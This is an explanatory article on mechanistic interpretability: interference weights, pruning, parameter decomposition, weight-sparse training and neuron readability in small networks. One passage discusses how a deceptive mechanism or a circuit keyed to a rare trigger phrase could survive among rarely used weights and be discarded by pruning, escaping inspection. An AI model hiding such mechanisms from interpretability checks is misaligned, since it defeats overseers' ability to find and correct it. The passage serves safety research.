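Olah and colleagues tried their definitions on a network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Copying requires only 100 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights, the ones that connect each feature to itself. They stopped training early because the weights at that point looked more like those of a one-layer language model in which Anthropic researchers had first suspected interference.

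They then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the corresponding weight in the other. The 100 real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent between the two networks, so a connection could be strong in one and absent or negative in the other. With full training, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match.

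Comparing seeds can help identify interference weights without knowing the right answer, but only if those weights differ between runs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on data with different patterns of correlation. The arrangement of features varied widely between seeds when the inputs were independent, but it was nearly the same for every seed when correlations linked all the classes in a ring, so the features also overlapped in nearly the same way. Real data are full of correlations, so a weight that appears in two models may still be interference.

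### Why small weights cannot be dropped

Weights are much harder to read because the real ones are not always the largest. To show why, Olah and colleagues built a harder toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. It had to reproduce a set of random connections instead of copying. The features formed eight groups of 16, and each group had about a tenth of its possible internal connections, with strengths between 0 and 1. That makes roughly 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights.

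In the trained toy network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a cut-off high enough to remove the interference would also remove real connections. The same overlap had appeared in the one-layer language model, for a feature that detects base64-encoded text. The researchers did not find a toy network that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to convergence, so it is unclear how much of the overlap in the toy network comes from incomplete training.

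In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this network from its description. They reproduced its behaviour reliably only when they froze the first weight matrix at its random starting values, which prevents the network from learning how to arrange its input features. Their version supports the general phenomenon more than the details of the original experiment.

Arora and colleagues also questioned testing weights one at a time. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strong, and send +3 and −3 to the same output. Removing either weight alone damages the network, so both seem useful, but removing both changes nothing. They instead learned a score for every virtual weight. At each training step, they chose a random number *k*, mostly kept the *k* weights with the highest scores, and adjusted all the scores to reduce the loss.

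The learned scores identified the real weights far better than weight size, co-activation or expected residual attribution did. Keeping only the best-scoring weights reduced the loss below that of the complete network, so the interference in this network was measurably harmful and the scores were good enough to remove it.

### Every connection in a one-layer transformer

Unlike a toy network, a language model has no known ideal weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer small enough for them to write out every virtual weight. The model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

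They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP block and multiplied out the weights along every path. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, in six families:

| What the weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to next-token score | 21 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 17 million |
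| Attended token or position to next-token score, through a head | 84 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, through a head | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, which set a head's attention | 105 million |

The model has no rescaling step, so apart from the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce its calculations exactly.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a next-token score is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Contributions from other paths outweigh it. No path gives "E" its highest score, either. The MLP path scores "ATION" highest, and the attention path scores "ely" highest. "E" has the highest total score because every path scores it fairly high.

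The "utions" weight arises because 4,096 tokens have to share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It connects one token directly to another, so it cannot be an artefact of the transcoder. It also does not depend on superposition among neurons, which some researchers now think the field overestimated.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues used two measures to find such weights. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions. In general it is

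effectiveness = ½ E[Var<sub>*p*</sub>(*a*)],

where *a* lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all the possible next tokens, Var<sub>*p*</sub> is the variance of those amounts under the model's predicted probabilities, and E is the average over text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the score of token *j*, it becomes

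½ *w*<sup>2</sup> E[*s*<sup>2</sup>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)],

where *s* is the activation of the source and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability of token *j*.

If the source has an activation of 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore be nearly irrelevant if it supports a token that is never plausible when the source is active. (*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar point about SAEs, in which interference depends on how the data use the features as well as on how much their directions overlap.)

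Helpfulness also takes into account whether the effect was good:

helpfulness = E[loss without the weight − loss with the weight].

A positive value means the weight improves predictions. In the example with a probability of 0.3, removing the weight of 1 raises the loss by 0.79 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when another token does. The weight helps overall only if the token comes next more than 21% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring their average helpfulness takes a lot of text. The "utions" weight is easier to judge because the token never comes next.

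The researchers calculated effectiveness for every weight, using 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness took too much computation to calculate for every weight, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective continuations of "IN" were all in capitals and easy to pronounce, with "T" first and "E" second.

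Raw weights were sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights led to East Asian punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages did much worse, with its largest weights leading to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic ones down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

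Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, which expected residual attribution misses when the target stays off. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues recalculated whether the feature would be active without the weight. One feature activates on line breaks in blocks of code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its most important direct weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides a signal that the text is code at all of these tokens, and the negative weights keep the feature off everywhere except at line breaks.

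Across the model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness could not be used to tell them apart.

### How many weights remain after pruning

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. They measured the loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38.

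| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing 85% of the weights therefore lost only 1.4% of what the model gained over random guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. The remaining 50 million weights are still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Pruning until the number of weights roughly matched the number of parameters made the predictions much worse.

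A better measure than effectiveness would probably not solve this. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the positive values are tiny and could be noise, but clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample.

Keeping every helpful weight is a strict requirement, so the researchers also estimated how many weights would preserve most of the total help. Preserving 90% would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, so they could be wrong in the way that Arora and colleagues describe. Even 8 million is almost three times the original model's 2.9 million weights, but the larger set might be more useful if people could understand it, since they can't understand the original weights.

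Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The 331 million virtual weights all come from 2.9 million parameters, so most of them must be determined by the others. For example, if a thousand tokens end words and another thousand begin them, connecting every pair takes a million helpful weights. With one unit for each group, a single weight could express the same rule.

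The transcoder and attention heads are also imperfect units, since some of the transcoder's features have several meanings and the heads probably do too. Other researchers are trying to find better units by decomposing the parameters, or to avoid the problem by training models with few weights. Turner and colleagues' measures could help judge these attempts, since nearly all the weights should be ineffective or harmful in a good basis. The measures would be hard to use on the largest models because they take a lot of computation.

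### Whether safety research can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think that alignment research can probably set interference weights aside. These weights are close to noise, and training puts no pressure on the model to preserve them. A mechanism for deliberate deception would presumably need many weights working together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If so, researchers could look for it among the real weights alone. But Olah and colleagues aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They think it may determine whether global analysis is possible at all.

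The practical tests for interference average over ordinary text, so they can miss weights that are useful only rarely. A weight that improves the prediction by 5 nats on one token in a billion has an average helpfulness of 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, a third of what each virtual weight in the tiny transformer would have if all of them contributed equally. A circuit that responds to a rare trigger phrase could consist entirely of such weights, and pruning might remove it along with the noise. Even if real weights are enough for alignment, researchers could therefore discard the ones they most need to examine.

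Attackers can also choose inputs that exploit interference. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the target, but activating all 400 by that amount adds 1. Ordinary inputs almost never activate so many unrelated features at once, but an attacker can search for one that does.

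Elhage and colleagues found early evidence for this link in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in both directions on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In the example they examined most closely, the ordinary network had twice as much average interference as the resistant one.

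Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making ResNet18, an image classifier, resistant to attacks reduces superposition. They couldn't test the reverse because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because training against attacks might make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Strongly attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many SAE features in the network's last stage as clean images did, which is expected if attacks work through many small overlaps between features.

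Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best adversarial attack on their toy classifiers from the weights alone. The attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks also transferred between networks whose features were arranged similarly. The success rate on a second network was 5% when the arrangements varied freely and 98% when correlations in the data fixed them.

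The same pattern appeared in vision transformers, but mostly under artificial conditions. The correlation between class overlaps and the side effects of an attack was 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Compression to two dimensions also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 59%, so such a classifier is unlikely to be used in practice. In a more realistic setting without forced compression, a strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

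These experiments suggest that ignoring interference is risky when assessing what an attacker could make a model do. However, they didn't involve language models, and they measured overlaps between features or classes without sorting individual virtual weights into real ones and interference. Researchers could run a closer test on Turner and colleagues' transformer by attacking it before and after removing its ineffective weights. Even if the pruned version were safer, developers couldn't repair the original in the same way, because no change to its parameters would delete just one virtual weight.

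## Decomposing parameters and training sparse networks

The tiny transformer's parameters determine all of its virtual weights, so the parameters are a natural place to look for better units. Parameter decomposition starts with a trained network and splits its weights into parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. Weight-sparse training forces most weights to zero while the network is learning. Some researchers build networks out of multiplications so that they can decompose the weights with linear algebra.

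### Parts that add up to the weights

A transcoder imitates part of a network but may use a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this a problem of mechanistic faithfulness. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead splits up the original weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of vectors of the same dimension, called parameter components. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if the weights involved are spread across several layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

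The decomposition has to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

For example, the network that stores three features in a plane has a weight matrix *W* with one column for each feature: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose we split *W* into three components, each keeping one column and setting the other two to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the first component alone gives the same output as the full network, (1, 0, 0), so the other two components are unnecessary for this input.

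We could also split *W* by rows, with one component for each dimension of the plane. These components also add up to *W*, but features 2 and 3 would each need both of them. The split by columns is better because each feature needs only one component. It also has more components than the plane has dimensions, so this kind of decomposition can separate features in superposition.

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has a loss for each requirement. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the *k* most important components and penalises any change in the output. The simplicity loss adds up

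|*λ*<sub>1</sub>|<sup>*p*</sup> + |*λ*<sub>2</sub>|<sup>*p*</sup> + …

for every matrix in the active components, where the *λ*s are the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) and *p* is less than 1. With *p* = 0.5, two directions of strength 1 cost 2, but a single direction of strength 2 costs only 1.41.

APD found one component per feature in a trained network that represented five features in two dimensions, although the components were about 10% too small. It also separated 100 simple functions that another network computed with only 50 neurons, even when those neurons were spread over two layers. But every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to guess *k* in advance, and gradients can be a poor estimate of what a component does.

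### Removing parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with much smaller pieces. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as

*W* ≈ *U*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *U*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each term is a subcomponent that measures the activations along one direction, *V*, and writes the result along another, *U*. Subcomponents that the network always uses together can later form one larger component.

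SPD also drops the fixed *k*. For every subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance *g* on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength. One with *g* = 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. The loss penalises changes in the network's output under these random removals, along with high values of *g* and any mismatch between *W* and the sum of its parts.

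Partial removals can reveal parts that cancel each other, such as the earlier pair of connections with strengths of 3 and −3. If a method always removed both together, the output wouldn't change and both would seem unimportant. But random multipliers of 0.9 and 0.2 would leave 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, which changes the output. Training then has to mark both as important or find a better split. For example, a single subcomponent could read the difference between the two features. They are always equally active, so that difference is zero and removing any share of the subcomponent is harmless.

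SPD recovered the directions in the five-feature network almost perfectly, and their lengths to within about 1%. On the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, it contradicted part of the APD result. APD had split the neurons' output weights into 100 components, one per function, but SPD found a single block that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier split came from a badly chosen *k*, which would mean that one wrong setting led APD to find structure the network didn't have.

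### A language model in 10,000 parts

Random removals rarely include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the removals that change the output most, but can weaken only subcomponents with low causal importance. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

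The stricter test is meant to ensure that explanations of single inputs can be combined into a global one. A decomposition could have one component for each training text, tuned to reproduce the network's output on that text alone. Each component would work perfectly with all the others removed, yet it would reveal nothing about how the network computes. This decomposition fails the test because leaving in some of the other components would ruin the output. If a decomposition passes, researchers can combine the components needed for two prompts and still get the right output on both.

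VPD also discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs, using a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. The penalty for one subcomponent that is fully important on six tokens in a batch is 6 × log<sub>2</sub>7, or about 16.8, while the combined penalty for two that are fully important on three tokens each is 2 × 3 × log<sub>2</sub>4 = 12.

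Earlier work had decomposed toy networks and one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for its token vectors. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but training left only about 10,000 in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Allowing anywhere from half to four times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their dictionary entries, so VPD seems to avoid feature splitting.

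The decomposed model's predictions depend on how much they removed:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Under the usual training objectives, replacing the model's MLP blocks with VPD did less damage than replacing them with transcoders at the same sparsity. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives. After they filtered out VPD's low-importance subcomponents, a language model judged the rest about as coherent as transcoder features.

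VPD adds the most for attention, which transcoders leave out. In the model's second layer, the two matrices that determine where each token attends use 15 and 48 subcomponents. That leaves 720 pairs to examine in each head, whereas a thousand features would give a million pairs. One pair makes the heads attend to the last few tokens. The researchers could see this from the weights, except for a sign, which they took from data. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so the mechanism is spread over several heads.

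They also looked for the subcomponents behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Keeping just six subcomponents raised this to 0.90 and gave a neat explanation, in which one path carried "female" forward from "princess" and another marked "lost" as a verb that a pronoun could follow. But the adversary could push the probability below 0.0005 by choosing which of the removed subcomponents to restore. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A circuit chosen to withstand the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.44.

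The researchers tested editing on emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for them. They picked a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then began to predict surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when it fine-tuned only a subcomponent specific to German.

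VPD's biggest weakness is that a longer adversarial search still breaks it. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when all the model's weight matrices are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random interference in parts of the network that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations to combine. Even so, their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for larger models. That may be true of the computation required, but the princess example suggests that the resulting circuits could be too large to read.

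### When mechanisms share weights

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of components, one for each mechanism. Suppose a network has mechanisms A, B and C, and that one setting of the weights runs only A and B while another runs only A. For decomposition to work, subtracting fixed components from the original weights must produce both settings, and C's component must be the same whether or not B is present. A network could have separable mechanisms without meeting these requirements.

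The earlier example, in which two opposite features share a single weight of 2, shows the difficulty. Splitting that weight into two components of 1 would give each feature only half the weight it needs, so the decomposition has to return one component for both features.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, a defender of the method argued that the condition restricts little because a network can't have more independent mechanisms than its parameters have room for, even though a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. A commenter on the forum's post about *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) objected that when a matrix processes many overlapping features, SPD can only return the whole matrix as one block. According to the commenter, SPD finds separate parts only if the features are few enough to form an ordinary set of coordinates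 on one side of the matrix.

One of the toy results fits this objection. Bushnaq and colleagues passed the five features through an extra two-dimensional layer that left them unchanged, and SPD treated that layer as one block. They consider this correct because the layer does the same thing to every feature, but it does not show which features pass through the layer. The language model's matrices did not all become single blocks, since each token needed only about 2% of the subcomponents in use.

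### Training with few weights

Weight-sparse training avoids the need to untangle a dense network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the share they kept from 100%. Weight size was a poor guide to usefulness in the tiny transformer, but here the network keeps training after each cut and can adapt to it.

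A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of others, so circuits should be smaller. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each offer two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest sufficient circuit:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which attention and MLP layers read and write.
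2. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text.
3. They trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes, until they had the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many nonzero weights between their nodes as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections in total, so a researcher who didn't know the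 task might be able to find this circuit by reading the weights.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that studying a sparse model can reveal something about dense ones, at least for this task.

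Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that they are unlikely ever to match the capability of the leading models.

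A sparse model trained from scratch may also work differently from the models people use. As a preliminary answer, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They train it so that combinations of the two models behave like the dense one. If this works at scale, researchers could study the sparse model in place of the dense one, but it would again be an imitation whose mechanisms need checking.

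### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can perform a task well without showing how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than a dense model's. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match the original models.

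The most basic test used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy of over 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "she" or "he". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but there was no reason to expect the full model to contain a circuit for it at all.

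Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked. On the pronoun task, an attention head in the full model attended strongly to the person's name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. In a circuit for another task, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names after pruning.

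The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used the second rule and were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

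This is partly because removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the model's final rescaling step then enlarges what remains, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can be enough. Holding the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger but improved performance on same-gender sentences in only one of the two models Drori compared.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruins its performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but a node can be necessary both before and after pruning while playing a different role. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.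 A commenter on Drori's post reported the same problem in circuits from parameter decomposition and recommended addressing it with an adversarial test, which the six-part princess circuit failed.

### When a single weight matters

Another way around the pruning problem is to study each weight over ordinary text, without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on weights from MLP layers:

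1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most.
2. They showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, as short computer programs. A rule might pick out words such as "called" and "shouted".
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied, and then only where it did not, and measured the loss each time.

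Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, so that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text. The limit on how much text a rule can cover excludes rules that apply everywhere, which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

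The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only those whose rules reliably passed across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

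The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. Pythia was trained on much more varied text, and Gao and colleagues' model was trained on code. Single weights in the dense models also seldom had much effect, which makes any rule harder to confirm. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the strictest test.

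Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. The rules also describe only when a weight matters. For example, a rule might show that a weight affects predictions after "shouted", but not what it contributes there or which other weights it interacts with.

### Networks built from products

The gap between a weight and its effect comes partly from the threshold in functions such as ReLU. A bilinear layer has no such threshold. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. For example, a unit with two inputs might compute

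(2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>) = 2*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 5*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>.

We can put these coefficients in a symmetric matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 2.5s elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 4.5 and −0.5, so the same unit computes

2.25(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> − 0.25(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

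The first term has a coefficient nine times as large as the second, so the unit responds mainly when both inputs have the same sign. We learned this from the weights, without running the unit on any data.

Adding layers makes the calculation much larger. A second bilinear layer multiplies the results of the first, which gives products of four inputs, and a third gives products of eight. With 100 inputs, a full table of the eight-input products would have 10<sup>16</sup> entries. Tensor networks represent such a table as many small tables joined together, so researchers can work with it without writing it out.

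In *Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues used this kind of structure to decompose all the weights of a three-layer image classifier together. Their algorithm resembles a singular value decomposition of the whole network, and it found the most important input patterns for each digit in photographs of house numbers. They could also rewrite the model as a tree with strokes and partial digits at the bottom. The first two layers combine a handful of these at a time, and the last layer mixes many of the results to choose a digit. The connections were also sparse, although the algorithm was designed only to find a small number of directions.

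A decomposition that uses no data doesn't show which combinations of inputs occur, so a large coefficient may be as irrelevant as a large interference weight. The method also requires a network built from products, but most language models use other activation functions, as well as attention and rescaling steps that are not simple products of their inputs. Researchers would have to train new models in this form or approximate existing ones.

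## Neurons as the units of a whole-network map

Transcoders, parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training all rest on the view that an ordinary network's neurons are poor units of analysis. If that view is wrong, researchers could map the whole network using its existing neurons. They could read the connections directly from the stored weights, without having to account for a second model's errors and shortcuts.

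In many current language models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. They produce a "gate" total *g* and an "up" total *u*, and the activation is

*a* = *u* × *g* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>).

When *g* is far below zero, the activation is close to zero. An earlier neuron has two virtual weights to a later one, one to its gate total and one to its up total. Suppose these weights are 2 and −3. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 and nothing else contributes, the later neuron's activation is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3, so it subtracts about 5.3 times its output vector from the residual stream. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and each pole can have its own meaning.

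A map like this is useful only if people can tell what the poles mean. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that people mostly can, and that the field gave up on neurons because it misread its best-known evidence.

### The car and dog circuit

Much of that evidence came from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. A car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. If this was superposition, some later neuron should respond to that particular combination and recover "car" from it. Cammarata now says that nothing does. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

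According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata thinks the "dog" neurons actually detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits this description, and later layers use the signal for both cars and dogs.

Researchers made this mistake partly because they used to identify a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include far more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to show dogs even when the neuron detected something more general. Cammarata's team now keeps the generated images close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looks at what makes a neuron's activation most negative.

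With these methods, the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts looks like a detector of V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The water jets and round shapes make this description more convincing, because it is easy to invent one that fits only cats and cars.

### Coarser neurons in smaller networks

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which was another reason for pessimism. Cammarata blames the architecture. He compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, using the same training data and a similar number of parameters (DeepTech深科技, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？*, 2026). In ConvNeXt, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

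He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones instead had several neurons for specific kinds.

Cammarata's networks were broadly readable at every size, and neurons in the smaller networks covered coarser concepts rather than the unrelated ones that superposition would have produced. Suppose a layer has two neurons to represent sports cars, vans, poodles and beagles. It could use one neuron for cars and one for dogs, and lose the difference between a sports car and a van. With superposition it could keep all four, for example by putting sports cars and poodles at opposite poles of one neuron and vans and beagles at opposite poles of the other. Sports cars and poodles would then share a neuron only because they rarely appear together.

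In a harsher test, he cut the layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. This part of InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for different angles, and two others detected round shapes.

I expect this would trouble a defender of superposition less than the car neurons would. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were rare. Curves and circles appear in most photographs, so the theory doesn't predict much sharing in mixed3b. Any particular kind of car is rare, so the late layers are a fairer test of the theory.

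A neuron can also have several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists one way this can happen, in which features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. The two tasks with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the earlier example of hidden modules are like this. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't guarantee that neurons are readable, and Cammarata needs separate evidence that they are.

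### How a neuron grows offshoots

Some neurons in language models still respond to odd mixtures of text. Cammarata attributes most of these to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related text during training, then to text related to that. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

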